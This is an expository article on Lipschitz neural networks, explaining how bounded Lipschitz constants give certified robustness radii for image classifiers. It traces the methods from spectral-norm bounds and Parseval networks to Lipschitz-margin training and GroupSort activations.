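# Lipschitz neural networks and the algebra behind their certified robustness

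## What a Lipschitz constant guarantees about a classifier

A Lipschitz neural network has a limit on how fast its output can change as its input changes. If the input moves a distance d, the output moves at most L·d, where L is the same number for every pair of inputs. The smallest such L is the network's Lipschitz constant, named after the German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz (1832–1903). *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on such networks, traces the inequality to his 1864 study of Fourier series.

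The Lipschitz constant matters most for classifiers, networks that assign an input to one of several classes. Knowing an image classifier's constant lets us compute, for each image, a distance within which no change to the pixels, even one chosen by an attacker, can alter the predicted class. Researchers call this distance a certified radius, and computing it takes one ordinary run of the network and one division. They want this guarantee because of a weakness in classifiers discovered in 2013.

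### Adversarial examples

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label. They could not solve this exactly, so they used an optimisation routine that weighed the size of the change against the network's error and kept every pixel within its legal range. For every network and sample they tried, the routine found a change that worked and was hard to see. They made AlexNet, a leading image-recognition network of the time, label a row of unrelated pictures "ostrich". They called the altered images adversarial examples.

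Random noise hardly ever produces such a change. One of their networks, trained on the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, made no errors when they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel. Optimised changes averaging 0.058 per pixel made the same network misclassify every training image.

Researchers have proposed many defences since, but many of the early ones were later broken. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) cites work in which attackers circumvented seven of nine defences accepted in 2018 by ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and later evaluators broke all thirteen defences they examined from 2018 to 2020. The seven had made it hard for an attack program to work out which way to change the pixels, but harmful changes still existed. *Position* (2025), a paper on certified robustness and security, says this pattern arises because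 each defence responds to a specific attack and offers little resistance to a different one.

A proof of robustness covers every perturbation up to a stated size, whereas a failed attack does not rule out that a better one would succeed. Adversarial training (training on attacked images) gives no such proof. Formal verification and randomised smoothing do, but both need more computation per image than a Lipschitz bound, and the guarantee from randomised smoothing holds only with a chosen probability.

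### Distances, constants and matrices

An image made of n numbers is a point in n-dimensional space. A perturbation δ is a list of changes to those numbers, and the usual measure of its size is the Euclidean, or ℓ2, norm, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²). Pixel values here run from 0 to 1. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, each stored in steps of 1/255. A perturbation of norm 36/255 could change one number by 36 steps, or 1,296 numbers by one step each.

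A classifier turns the image x into a list of scores F(x), one per class, and predicts the class with the highest score. Its Lipschitz constant L is the smallest number for which

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖₂ for every pair of inputs x and x′.

The Lipschitz constant applies to the classifier's scores. As Brau and colleagues point out, the predicted label has no Lipschitz constant because it jumps from one class to another at a boundary.

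The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer Wx + b, with weight matrix W and bias b, is the spectral norm ‖W‖₂. Subtracting one output from another cancels the bias and leaves W(x − x′), so the constant is the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector. This factor is the largest singular value of W. The singular values are the factors by which W stretches or shrinks vectors along a set of perpendicular directions. Any layer that never increases the distance between two inputs is 1-Lipschitz, and a linear layer is 1-Lipschitz when its spectral norm is at most 1. An orthogonal matrix is a square matrix Q with QᵀQ = I, where I is the identity matrix. It preserves the length of every vector because ‖Qv‖² = vᵀQᵀQv = vᵀv = ‖v‖².

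The later theory expresses these facts as matrix inequalities. For symmetric matrices, A ⪯ B means that B − A has no negative eigenvalue or, equivalently, that vᵀAv ≤ vᵀBv for every vector v. So WᵀW ⪯ c²I means that ‖Wv‖² ≤ c²‖v‖² for every v, and W lengthens no vector by more than a factor of c. A linear layer with weight matrix W is therefore 1-Lipschitz exactly when WᵀW ⪯ I. Every matrix W satisfies WᵀW ⪯ ‖W‖₂²·I. *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Araujo, Havens and colleagues, 2023) treats this bound as the simplest case of the condition from which it derives several kinds of layer. The ordering is only partial, so some matrices cannot be compared. For example, neither of the diagonal matrices with diagonal entries (1, 0) and (0, 1) lies below the other.

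### The certified radius

For an image x, let a be the score of the predicted class and b the highest score of any other class. The margin is m = a − b. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) gives the following derivation of how long a perturbation δ must be to change the prediction.

At x + δ some other class has caught up with the old winner. It is enough to consider the runner-up, because a class further down has a wider gap to close. Write a′ and b′ for the two new scores, so that b′ ≥ a′. The whole list of scores has moved by some distance, and leaving out every score but these two can only make that distance smaller. The list has therefore moved at least

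√((a − a′)² + (b − b′)²).

The smallest change that closes the gap m between the top score a and the runner-up b moves both to their midpoint, (a + b)/2. Each score moves m/2, so the Euclidean distance is √((m/2)² + (m/2)²) = m/√2. If only the top score changed, the distance would be m.

Now the Lipschitz constant comes in. The scores can have moved at most L·‖δ‖₂, and they have moved at least m/√2. Hence

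‖δ‖₂ ≥ m / (√2 · L).

The right-hand side is the certified radius, and any perturbation shorter than it leaves the prediction unchanged. The two scores may tie when the perturbation is exactly that long.

The √2 can also be explained geometrically. If we plot the two scores as a point in the plane, ties lie on the diagonal, and the perpendicular distance from the point to the diagonal is m/√2. *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization* (2020) similarly describes the certificate as the largest ball around F(x) in the space of scores within which the predicted class keeps the highest score. Dividing the ball's radius by L gives the certified radius in the space of images.

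Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a survey, come at the result from the other end and ask how fast the margin can change. The difference between two scores is the score list multiplied by a vector with one entry 1, one entry −1 and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length √2, so the margin can fall by at most √2·L per unit of movement in the input. The argument extends through Hölder's inequality to any ℓp norm, ‖v‖ₚ = (Σ|vᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), and gives the radius

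m / (2^(1−1/p) · L),

provided that L refers to the same norm. For p = 2 the factor is √2. For ℓ∞, where the size of a perturbation is its largest single change, the factor is 2, and for ℓ1, which adds up all the changes, it is 1.

This radius is the largest that L alone can guarantee. Zhang and colleagues note that for some function with constant L, a perturbation of exactly this length makes the two scores equal. Certifying a larger radius requires more information about the network. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) describes one refinement, which computes a separate constant for each pair of classes and checks the margin over each rival class against that pair's constant. The true constant of a pair never exceeds √2·L, and it can be much smaller when the final layer has similar weights for the two classes.

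A certificate proves that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a network labels a cat "dog" with a large margin, it also labels every image within the certified radius "dog", and the certificate is still valid. Brau and colleagues remark that certifying correctness would require the true label at the moment of use, and that no current method is close to doing this. The certificate also covers only images within the certified radius, and Szegedy and colleagues had already observed that the same object from another viewpoint can lie far away in pixel space.

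For this reason researchers report results on test images whose true labels they know. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Certified robust accuracy (CRA) at radius ε is the share that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) includes correctness in its formula for the radius, which measures the margin from the true class's score and sets the radius to zero when that margin is negative.

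Certified robust accuracy (CRA) is a lower bound on the share of inputs for which the network is both correct and robust, since the nearest point that the network labels differently may lie well outside the certified ball. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound, because a stronger attack may succeed on inputs where a weaker one failed.

### From one layer to a whole network

The derivation assumed that L is known. For a deep network, which is a chain of layers, the constants of the layers supply a bound at once. If f comes first and g second, then

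‖g(f(x)) − g(f(x′))‖ ≤ Lip(g) · ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ Lip(g) · Lip(f) · ‖x − x′‖,

where Lip stands for the Lipschitz constant. The same step works for a third layer and a fourth, so the product of all the constants bounds the constant of the whole network. Activation functions, the simple nonlinear operations between the linear layers, count as layers too. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has constant 1. The sigmoid has constant 1/4, a value that Luo and colleagues supply as a correction to earlier work that had put it at 1.

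The product of the layers' spectral norms can be far larger than the network's true Lipschitz constant. Suppose that one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and that the next does the reverse. Each has spectral norm 2, so the product bound is 4, but together they return every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. Ten such pairs in a row have a bound of about a million, and their true constant is still 1. Real networks are less contrived, but Luo and colleagues describe the product bound as quick to compute and typically loose. Overestimating L by a factor of 100 shrinks the certified radius by the same factor.

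If every layer is 1-Lipschitz, the product of the layers' constants is 1 at any depth. Brau and colleagues call this by far the most common design in the literature. Small excesses over 1 compound with depth, so fifty layers with a constant of 1.1 each have a product of about 117.

### From margins to radii

Suppose a network gives the predicted class a score of 2.1 and the runner-up 0.9, so the margin is 1.2. If L = 1, the certified radius is 1.2/√2, or about 0.85. If L = 50, the radius is about 0.017.

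Papers on image classifiers usually report CRA at ε = 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, and sometimes at 1. With L = 1, the example passes at the first three radii and fails at ε = 1. With L = 50, it fails at all four. The table gives the margin an image needs at each radius, and its last column converts the radius into a uniform change across a CIFAR-10 image.

| Test radius ε | Margin needed if L = 1 | Margin needed if L = 50 | Equal change to all 3,072 values, in steps of 1/255 |
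|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 ≈ 0.14 | 0.20 | 10.0 | 0.65 |
| 72/255 ≈ 0.28 | 0.40 | 20.0 | 1.3 |
| 108/255 ≈ 0.42 | 0.60 | 29.9 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 70.7 | 4.6 |

Rescaling the scores does not change the certified radius, which depends only on the ratio of the margin to the Lipschitz constant. Dividing all the second network's scores by 50 lowers its constant to 1, but it also lowers the margin to 0.024, so the radius is still 0.017.

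Brau and colleagues illustrate the point by plotting how the margins of two classifiers change as a single CIFAR-10 image moves towards the decision boundary. One classifier is an ordinary ResNet-56, a 56-layer convolutional network, and the other is 1-Lipschitz. The ResNet-56 starts with a margin of 10.2 and loses all of it within a distance of about 0.07. The 1-Lipschitz model has a certified radius of about 0.24, which by the formula corresponds to a margin of about 0.34. Its margin is therefore about thirty times smaller than the ResNet's, but its certified radius is more than three times the distance over which the ResNet loses its margin. The ResNet's Lipschitz constant L must be at least about 100, because its margin falls at a rate of about 146 over that distance and the rate cannot exceed √2·L.

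This is only one image, so it doesn't show how often the gap is this wide. If anything, though, the comparison understates the gap for this image. The ResNet's prediction was observed to change at a distance of 0.07, while the other model's prediction provably cannot change within 0.24, and that model's true boundary may lie further out.

Every feed-forward network made of standard layers has a finite Lipschitz constant (the attention layers of transformers are an exception), so the formula applies to ordinary networks in principle. It is of little use for them because ordinary training leaves the constant unknown and usually large. A useful certificate needs large margins as well as a small, known constant. Brau and colleagues warn that a 1-Lipschitz network trained without regard to margins may give certificates that are correct but close to zero, which is why later work developed losses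 that enlarge the margins.

If two images of different classes lie a distance d apart and the network labels both correctly, their certified radii can add up to at most d. Otherwise, some point between them would have to carry both labels. A classifier can reach this limit in at least one simple setting. Any two distinct inputs made only of zeros and ones lie exactly 1 apart in the ℓ∞ norm. For such inputs, Zhang and colleagues use distances to the nearest example of each class to construct a 1-Lipschitz classifier that certifies a radius of 1/2 at every data point.

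## 2013–2018: measuring and penalising the sensitivity of each layer

In their 2013 paper on adversarial examples, Szegedy and colleagues also bounded a network's sensitivity one layer at a time, computing a bound on the spectral norm of every weight layer in AlexNet. The norm is harder to compute for a convolutional layer, which slides one small set of weights across the whole image, than for a fully connected one. A convolution acts on each spatial frequency separately through a small matrix, which can be computed with a Fourier transform of the weights. The layer's norm is the largest norm among these matrices.

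AlexNet's five convolutional layers had bounds of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11, and its three fully connected layers had bounds of 3.12, 4 and 4. Their product, leaving out the normalisation layers, is about 793,000. With that value of L, an image would need a margin of about 158,000 to have a certified radius of 36/255.

Szegedy and colleagues stressed that a small enough bound rules out adversarial examples, but a large bound does not prove that they exist. They suggested penalising each layer's bound during training, but did not test the idea.

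### How loose the product can be

The earlier pair of layers that cancel each other, with weight matrices diag(2, 0.5) and diag(0.5, 2), has a product bound of 4 but a true constant of 1. The bound is too high because a norm measures the largest stretch but not its direction. The first matrix doubles one coordinate and the second doubles the other, so no vector is doubled twice. The product of two successive matrices' norms is exact only if some vector that the first stretches most comes out in a direction that the second stretches most.

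Putting a ReLU between the two matrices does not help, because scaling a number by a positive factor before a ReLU is the same as scaling it afterwards. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, use this property to prove that any ReLU network can be rewritten to have an arbitrarily large product bound without changing its outputs. They also give an example in which the true constant is zero. If y = ReLU(1000x) and z = ReLU(−1000y), the product bound is a million, but y is never negative, so z is always 0.

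Computing the exact constant would avoid the problem, but *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Virmaux and Scaman, 2018) proved that this is NP-hard. No known algorithm does it in time polynomial in the size of the network, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The paper instead gave two upper bounds. AutoLip works for any function that software can differentiate automatically. SeqLip refines it for fully connected networks and was sometimes up to 8 times smaller. Both bounds were still extremely large for networks such as AlexNet, and the paper left open whether the true constants were large too.

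Later measurements suggest that the product is so large mostly because the bound is loose. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, compared the product with a lower bound, the steepest slope they found at any training example. For ResNet-50, a 50-layer network trained on the ImageNet photograph collection, the product was about 40 orders of magnitude larger. It was already around 10²⁷ before training.

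The true constant could lie anywhere between the two. To look for steeper places, Khromov and Singh took the 1,000 images at which a smaller network, ResNet-18, was steepest and blended them with one another. The slopes rose by less than a factor of 2. In a two-dimensional toy problem, they sampled the whole input region densely, with a million points. The steepest slope there was 144, against 136 at the training points and a product bound of 389. Sampling could have missed a steeper spot, but these results make it unlikely that the product describes how ResNet-50 behaves near real images.

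### A guarantee around one image

A certificate can use a Lipschitz constant that holds only near the image being classified. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) bounded the slope only in a ball around that image. They argued that an ideal classifier is nearly flat over large regions and changes sharply between classes. The sharp transitions determine its global constant, which therefore overstates the slope around images far from them.

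Let g_j(y) be the score of the predicted class minus the score of class j at the point y. Choose a radius R, and let M_j(R) be the largest length that the gradient of g_j reaches within distance R of the image x. On a straight line from x to x + δ, the gap g_j can shrink by at most M_j(R)·‖δ‖₂, provided that the line stays inside the ball. The prediction therefore cannot change as long as

‖δ‖₂ ≤ min{ R, min over j of g_j(x) / M_j(R) }.

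A larger R raises the first term but may lower the second, because a larger ball can contain points where the classifier is steeper. Hein and Andriushchenko searched for the R that gave the largest guarantee. The theorem covers any classifier with continuous gradients, and the guarantee is exact for a linear classifier.

The hard part is bounding M_j(R), which Hein and Andriushchenko did for networks with one hidden layer. Inside the ball, the input to a hidden unit with weight vector u can change by at most R·‖u‖₂, which limits the slope of its activation function. The same approach works in principle for deeper networks, but the amount of computation grows quickly because it has to follow almost every path through the layers separately.

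The experiments used networks with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The local guarantees were on average 1.4 to 8 times larger than those computed from layer norms, depending on the dataset and training method.

They also proposed cross-Lipschitz regularisation, which penalises the squared differences between the gradients of the class scores at the training images. It enlarged the guarantees on MNIST without hurting accuracy, but did not significantly improve them on CIFAR-10. They then applied it to a 32-layer residual network, in which layers add corrections to their own inputs. The attack needed perturbations two to three times larger than under weight decay or dropout, two standard methods against overfitting. They had no guarantee for that network because their bound covered only networks with one hidden layer.

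### Penalising departures from orthogonality

In *Parseval Networks* (2017), Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues tried to keep every layer of a deep network close to 1-Lipschitz. Their penalty on a weight matrix W is proportional to ‖WᵀW − I‖², the sum of the squared entries of WᵀW − I. For a square matrix, it is zero exactly when W is orthogonal. The penalty is also proportional to the sum of (s² − 1)² over the singular values s of W, so it penalises shrinking vectors as well as stretching them.

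Minimising this penalty fully after every training update would cost too much, so Cisse and colleagues took a single step:

W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW.

The step turns each singular value s into s + βs(1 − s²), which moves it towards 1 and leaves a value of exactly 1 unchanged. With their CIFAR-10 setting of β = 0.0003, a singular value of 1.1 only falls to about 1.09993. The method relies on thousands of such corrections to keep up with the changes that ordinary training makes to the weights.

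Residual layers needed a separate change because the sum of two 1-Lipschitz branches can have a Lipschitz constant of 2. Cisse and colleagues replaced the sum with a learned weighted average, which keeps the constant no higher than 1.

After training, the singular values in a fully connected network clustered tightly around 1. Cisse and colleagues tested robustness with a one-step attack. When the perturbation was about 1% as long as the image, a Parseval network classified 81.8% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, against 76.6% for the ordinary network. At a little over 2%, the figures were 69.1% and 67.2%, while the ordinary network with adversarial training reached 84.9%. These accuracies apply only to that attack, and the researchers did not compute certified radii.

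The penalty alone could not have supplied certified radii. It is one term in the sum that training minimises, so training can end with a norm above 1 if that fits the data better. A certificate requires an upper bound on the norms of the finished network, and that bound provides the guarantee whether or not training used a penalty. Cross-Lipschitz regularisation also measures slopes only at the training images, so it can miss steep slopes a short distance away.

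### Spectral normalisation and power iteration

Dividing a matrix by its spectral norm gives a matrix whose spectral norm is exactly 1, with no trade-off against the rest of the training objective. In *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018) built a training method on this fact, aiming for stable training rather than robustness. A generative adversarial network trains an image generator against a discriminator, a second network that tries to tell generated images from real ones. This training is often unstable, and limiting the discriminator's Lipschitz constant helps.

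The network stores an unrestricted matrix W and uses W/σ(W) in its place, where σ(W) is the spectral norm. A full singular value decomposition at every update would be slow, so Miyato and colleagues estimated σ(W) by power iteration:

1. Start with a random vector u.
2. Compute Wᵀu and divide it by its length. Call the result v.
3. Compute Wv and divide it by its length. This is the new u.
4. Take uᵀWv as the estimate of σ(W), or go back to step 2 for a better one.

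Each round multiplies the part of v along each singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value, so the direction with the largest singular value soon dominates. For example, the norm of diag(2, 0.5) is 2. If v starts with equal parts of both coordinates, the estimate is 1.944 after one round and 1.9998 after two. Convergence is slower when the two largest singular values are close together.

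Miyato and colleagues ran only one round per training update, starting from the previous update's u because the weights change little between updates. In a discriminator with seven convolutional layers, the norms mostly stayed within 0.05 of 1, although two layers' norms differed from 1 by more than 0.1 early in training.

Errors of this size did little harm in image generation, but they matter for a proof. Power iteration approaches the true norm from below, so dividing the weights by the estimate tends to leave each layer with a norm slightly above 1. If seven layers each have norm 1.05, the product of their norms is 1.41.

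The discrepancy was larger for convolutions. Miyato and colleagues rearranged the kernel (the small set of weights) into a matrix with one row per output channel and normalised it by that matrix's norm, which is not the norm of the convolution. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama proved in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) that the convolution's norm can be larger by a factor of up to √n, where n is the number of kernel positions that cover one input value. For a 3 × 3 kernel moving one pixel at a time, n is 9, so the factor is at most 3.

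### Lipschitz-margin training

Tsuzuku and colleagues combined the layer bounds with the certified radius. An image with true class t has a certified radius of at least c if F_t ≥ F_i + √2·c·L for every other class i. They made this condition part of training, in four steps for each batch of images:

1. Run the network and obtain the scores.
2. Compute an estimate of the upper bound L from the current weights.
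3. Add √2·c·L to every score except that of the true class.
4. Compute the usual loss from the altered scores and update the weights.

The true class must therefore outscore rivals that each get extra points, 10 when c = 36/255 and L = 50. Because the loss depends on L as well as on the scores, training can reduce it either by widening the margins or by making the network less sensitive. The user chooses c, and a very large value is counterproductive because the loss is then lowest for a network that gives every image the same scores.

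To compute L for realistic networks, Tsuzuku and colleagues combined the product rule with rules for networks that branch. They also included batch normalisation, a layer that rescales each channel using its average variance, which earlier work had ignored even though it affects L. For the linear parts, they used a version of power iteration that relies on automatic differentiation and takes about as much computation as adding one image to each batch.

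This estimate is good enough for training, but a certificate needs a true upper bound. Tsuzuku and colleagues therefore derived an error term to add to the estimate. For a single random start, their theorem guarantees a large enough error term with a probability of only about 20%. Repeating the process from many starts brings the probability close to 1. With twenty independent starts, the chance that all of them fail is about 1%. The alternative is to compute a full singular value decomposition.

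They tested the bound on a small network trained in the ordinary way, and split the gap between certified radius and successful attack into three factors. The computed L was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find anywhere. That slope was 1.13 times the steepest one they found near a typical image. The perturbation used by DeepFool, an attack program, was 1.82 times the radius implied by the slope near the image. Multiplied together, these factors make the successful perturbation roughly 80 times the certified radius.

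The slopes came from a search, so the true constants may be higher and the factor of 40 somewhat lower. Even so, nearly all the loss came from the product bound rather than from using a global constant instead of a local one. Avoiding the product of layer norms may therefore explain much of the advantage that Hein and Andriushchenko measured.

After Lipschitz-margin training, the small network's certified radii were large enough to include clearly visible changes to an image. Tsuzuku and colleagues also reported non-trivial guarantees for larger networks and better resistance to the attacks of the time. Unlike the networks trained with a penalty alone, theirs had a certified radius for each image, computed from the trained weights.

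### Training with the product bound in 2026

Most later research moved to tighter bounds, including those from semidefinite programming, or to layers that satisfy a bound by construction. Kuang and colleagues argue that researchers abandoned the product too early. The product is a loose bound for a network trained without regard to it, but training under a limit on the product can remove much of the slack.

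Part of the slack comes from the scaling of neurons, as in the diagonal example. Kuang and colleagues started with a three-layer ReLU network trained on MNIST, whose product bound was 26.78. A semidefinite programming method lowered the bound to 17.88 in 4 minutes 46 seconds. Searching only for a better scaling of the neurons, without changing the network's outputs, lowered the product to 21.94 in 31 seconds. Rescaling alone therefore achieved a little over half of the improvement in about a tenth of the time. The network was small and its initial bound modest, far from the 40 orders of magnitude of ResNet-50.

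Biases can also make the product bound loose. Two sine neurons with equal weights cancel if one is shifted by half a period, but the bound ignores the shift and counts both in full. Kuang and colleagues replaced the usual activation function with one that returns both the cosine and the sine of each input. A weighted sum of the two can represent any shift, so the biases become part of the weight matrices, and neurons that cancel appear as zero weights. The pair also preserves the length of very small changes, because sin² + cos² = 1, whereas a ReLU erases changes to negative inputs.

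They trained these networks with the product bound as an explicit constraint and compared them with four newer designs: Sandwich layers, almost-orthogonal layers, convex potential layers and SDP-based Lipschitz layers. At most of the Lipschitz limits they tested, their networks had lower cross-entropy, the standard classification loss. This shows that the product bound can be a competitive training constraint, but the result also reflects a new activation function and a new training method. Lower cross-entropy does not guarantee higher CRA either, because it is an average over images, and fewer of them may have the margin that a given radius requires.

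## From 2019: activation functions for 1-Lipschitz networks

Limiting the norm of every layer stops a network from being too sensitive, but can also make it much less sensitive than the limit allows. Training computes gradients backwards from the output, and in a network of 1-Lipschitz layers, each step back either keeps the gradient's length or shortens it. Researchers call this shortening "gradient attenuation". If each of twenty layers kept 90% of the length, only about 12% would reach the input.

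Attenuation reduces the certified radius. Suppose that the sign of a single 1-Lipschitz score F separates two classes. Then |F(x)| is a certified radius for x, and it never exceeds the distance from x to the decision boundary. Brau and colleagues point out that this distance, as a function of x, has slope 1 everywhere except on a set of zero volume, such as a line of kinks. Wherever F is flatter, the certified radius understates the distance. If the slope of F never exceeds 0.12, the certified radius is at most 12% of the distance.

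### Why ReLU cannot keep the gradient's length

In *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (2018, published at a conference in 2019), Anil, Lucas and Grosse considered networks with one output, weight matrices of spectral norm at most 1, and an activation function that acts on each number separately, never decreases and has slope at most 1, such as ReLU, tanh or sigmoid. They proved that if such a network has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere, it computes a linear function plus a constant.

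The proof starts at the output. Let zᵢ be the inputs to the last layer of activations φ, and let wᵢ be the output weights.

1. The gradient with respect to z has entries wᵢφ′(zᵢ). The earlier layers cannot lengthen it, so its length must already be 1.
2. The vector w has length at most 1, and each slope φ′(zᵢ) lies between 0 and 1. The length can therefore be 1 only if Σ wᵢ²(1 − φ′(zᵢ)²) = 0.
3. No term in this sum is negative, so every term is zero. Each unit either has no weight in the output or has slope 1 almost everywhere.
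4. A unit with slope 1 almost everywhere only adds a constant to its input. The last two linear layers therefore merge into one.
5. The same argument applies to the shortened network, and repeating it removes every activation.

The absolute value |x| is nonlinear and has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, so no network of this kind can compute it. An ordinary ReLU network can, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first layer has weights (1, −1) and the second has weights (1, 1), each with norm √2, so the product bound is 2 although the true Lipschitz constant is 1. Dividing the weights in both layers by √2 meets the norm limit but changes the output to |x|/2.

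With one hidden layer, no other choice of weights does better. A hidden ReLU with input weight uᵢ and output weight wᵢ can change the slope by at most |wᵢuᵢ|, and these changes add up to at most ‖w‖·‖u‖ ≤ 1, but the absolute value needs a change of 2, from −1 to 1. Anil and colleagues found that extra depth helps but ReLU networks still fall short.

### GroupSort and MaxMin

The theorem does not rule out activations that act on several numbers together or that decrease over part of their input range. Anil and colleagues chose the first kind with GroupSort, which divides a layer's numbers into groups of equal size and sorts each group. With groups of two, GroupSort is called MaxMin and replaces each pair (a, b) with (max(a, b), min(a, b)). Chernodub and Nowicki had proposed MaxMin in 2016 under another name.

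For example, MaxMin turns (3, −1, 0, 4) into (3, −1, 4, 0). Both vectors have length √26, because sorting only rearranges the numbers. Near any point without ties, the rearrangement is fixed, so backpropagation applies its reverse to the gradient, which preserves the gradient's length too.

MaxMin can still shrink the distance between two inputs. It sends both (1, 2) and (2, 1) to (2, 1), so two points that were √2 apart become one. It folds the plane along the line a = b, and this fold makes the activation nonlinear without ever moving two points further apart.

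The absolute value now takes three steps:

1. Multiply x by the column (1/√2, −1/√2), which has length 1, to get (x/√2, −x/√2).
2. Apply MaxMin to get (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2).
3. Multiply by the row (1/√2, −1/√2), also of length 1, to get |x|/2 + |x|/2 = |x|.

For x = −3, the pair is about (−2.12, 2.12). Sorting swaps the two numbers, and the output is 3. Conversely, absolute values and orthogonal matrices can reproduce MaxMin on any bounded set of inputs, so the two activations are equally expressive under the spectral-norm limit.

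Anil and colleagues proved that if a norm-constrained network has gradient length 1 almost everywhere, all the singular values of its weight matrices can be set to 1 without changing its outputs. Spectral normalisation limits only the largest singular value, so the others can shrink. Anil and colleagues therefore paired GroupSort with Björck and Bowie's iterative method, which moves every singular value close to 1.

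### How much the activation matters in practice

To measure expressiveness, Anil and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance between two probability distributions. This is the largest difference that any 1-Lipschitz function with one output can have between its average values on the two distributions. They chose one distribution concentrated at the origin and another spread over a sphere of radius 1 around it. The distance between these is exactly 1, and the function that attains it is a cone with slope 1. The difference a trained network reaches shows how close it came to that cone.

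| Activation | 128 inputs, depth 3 | 128 inputs, depth 7 | 512 inputs, depth 3 | 512 inputs, depth 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Maxout (keeps only the largest of each group) | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| MaxMin | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Sorting the whole layer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The ReLU networks reached about half the maximum possible value, and more than doubling their depth added little. MaxMin networks did much better, but needed the extra depth to do so. Sorting the whole layer gave the best result in this experiment, although Anil and colleagues generally found such networks harder to train. The two forms of sorting are equally powerful in principle, since several MaxMin layers can sort a full list by repeatedly swapping pairs.

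The cone test favours activations that preserve gradients, because its solution has slope 1 by design. A second test estimated the distance between real images and the output of an image generator trained on CIFAR-10. Each network's estimate is a lower bound on the true distance, so higher is better. With nearly orthogonal weights, ReLU reached 1.39, MaxMin 2.08 and GroupSort with groups of nine 2.23. With spectral normalisation, the figures were 1.12, 1.62 and 1.41 respectively. MaxMin with spectral normalisation, the weaker constraint, therefore beat ReLU with nearly orthogonal weights.

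The differences were smaller in classification. On MNIST, with nearly orthogonal weights, the test error was 1.25% for MaxMin, 1.54% for ReLU, and 2.06% for sorting the whole layer. On CIFAR-10, a wide residual network with no Lipschitz constraint classified 94.57% of images correctly with MaxMin and 95.29% with ReLU. MaxMin thus did better than ReLU under a strict norm limit. This fits the theory, since an unconstrained network can make up for lost gradient with larger weights.

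Anil and colleagues also trained MNIST classifiers with a guaranteed Lipschitz constant of 10 and measured the singular values of their Jacobians, which give the slopes in different directions, at the training images. The ReLU network's largest singular values were nearer 8 than 10, and others were as low as about 4. The GroupSort network's singular values lay between 9 and 10. Under tight Lipschitz limits, up to about 10% of the ReLU units were active for every training image, so they acted as linear units. The theorem predicts this compromise, because a ReLU preserves the gradient only while it behaves linearly.

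The robustness tests used ℓ∞ perturbations on MNIST. MaxMin networks had higher clean accuracy and larger margins than ReLU networks. These tests do not measure how much MaxMin adds to ℓ2 certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

### Householder and N-activations

MaxMin always folds a pair along the same line, a = b. The Householder activation of Singla and colleagues (2022) makes the line a learned parameter. For a pair z and a unit vector v, it returns z if vᵀz is positive and the mirror image z − 2(vᵀz)v otherwise. A reflection preserves length, and both rules give the same output on the line where vᵀz = 0, so the function is continuous. Setting v = (1, −1)/√2 gives MaxMin.

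A fully connected network with learned folds can't represent any functions that it couldn't already represent with MaxMin. Rotating the pair, applying MaxMin and rotating back produces the same fold, and the neighbouring weight matrices can absorb both rotations without changing their norms. Any benefit must come from easier training or from layers whose weights are too restricted to include the rotations.

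Prach and Lampert (2023) avoided the theorem's restriction in the second way, with an activation that acts on each input separately but is not monotonic. Their N-activation rises with slope 1, falls with slope −1 and rises again with slope 1, like the letter N. With learned thresholds θ₁ ≤ θ₂, it equals x − 2θ₁ below θ₁, −x between the thresholds and x − 2θ₂ above θ₂. Because its slope is always 1 or −1, it preserves the gradient's length.

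A MaxMin network with spectral norms of at most 1 cannot reproduce the N-activation on the whole real line. If its output rises with slope 1 at both far ends, the norm limits force the two values in every sorted pair to change at the same rate, so the network is linear. On a bounded range, a MaxMin network can reproduce the N-activation. It can compute ||x| − 1|, which has slopes −1, 1, −1 and 1, and cutting off the leftmost piece leaves an N. Pixel values are bounded, so for images the N-activation reduces the number of layers needed but doesn't make new functions possible.

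### Which functions the networks can approximate

A class of 1-Lipschitz networks must at least be able to compute |x|. A stronger requirement is universal approximation, which means that for every 1-Lipschitz function and every tolerance, some network in the class stays within that tolerance of the function everywhere on a closed and bounded region. The classical universal approximation theorems do not establish this, because their constructions use networks with large Lipschitz constants.

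Anil and colleagues proved a substitute, the restricted Stone–Weierstrass lemma. Under this lemma, a collection of single-output 1-Lipschitz functions can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function on the region if it has two properties. First, the collection contains the pointwise maximum and minimum of any two of its functions. Second, for any two points and any two target values no further apart than the points, some function in the collection takes those values at those points.

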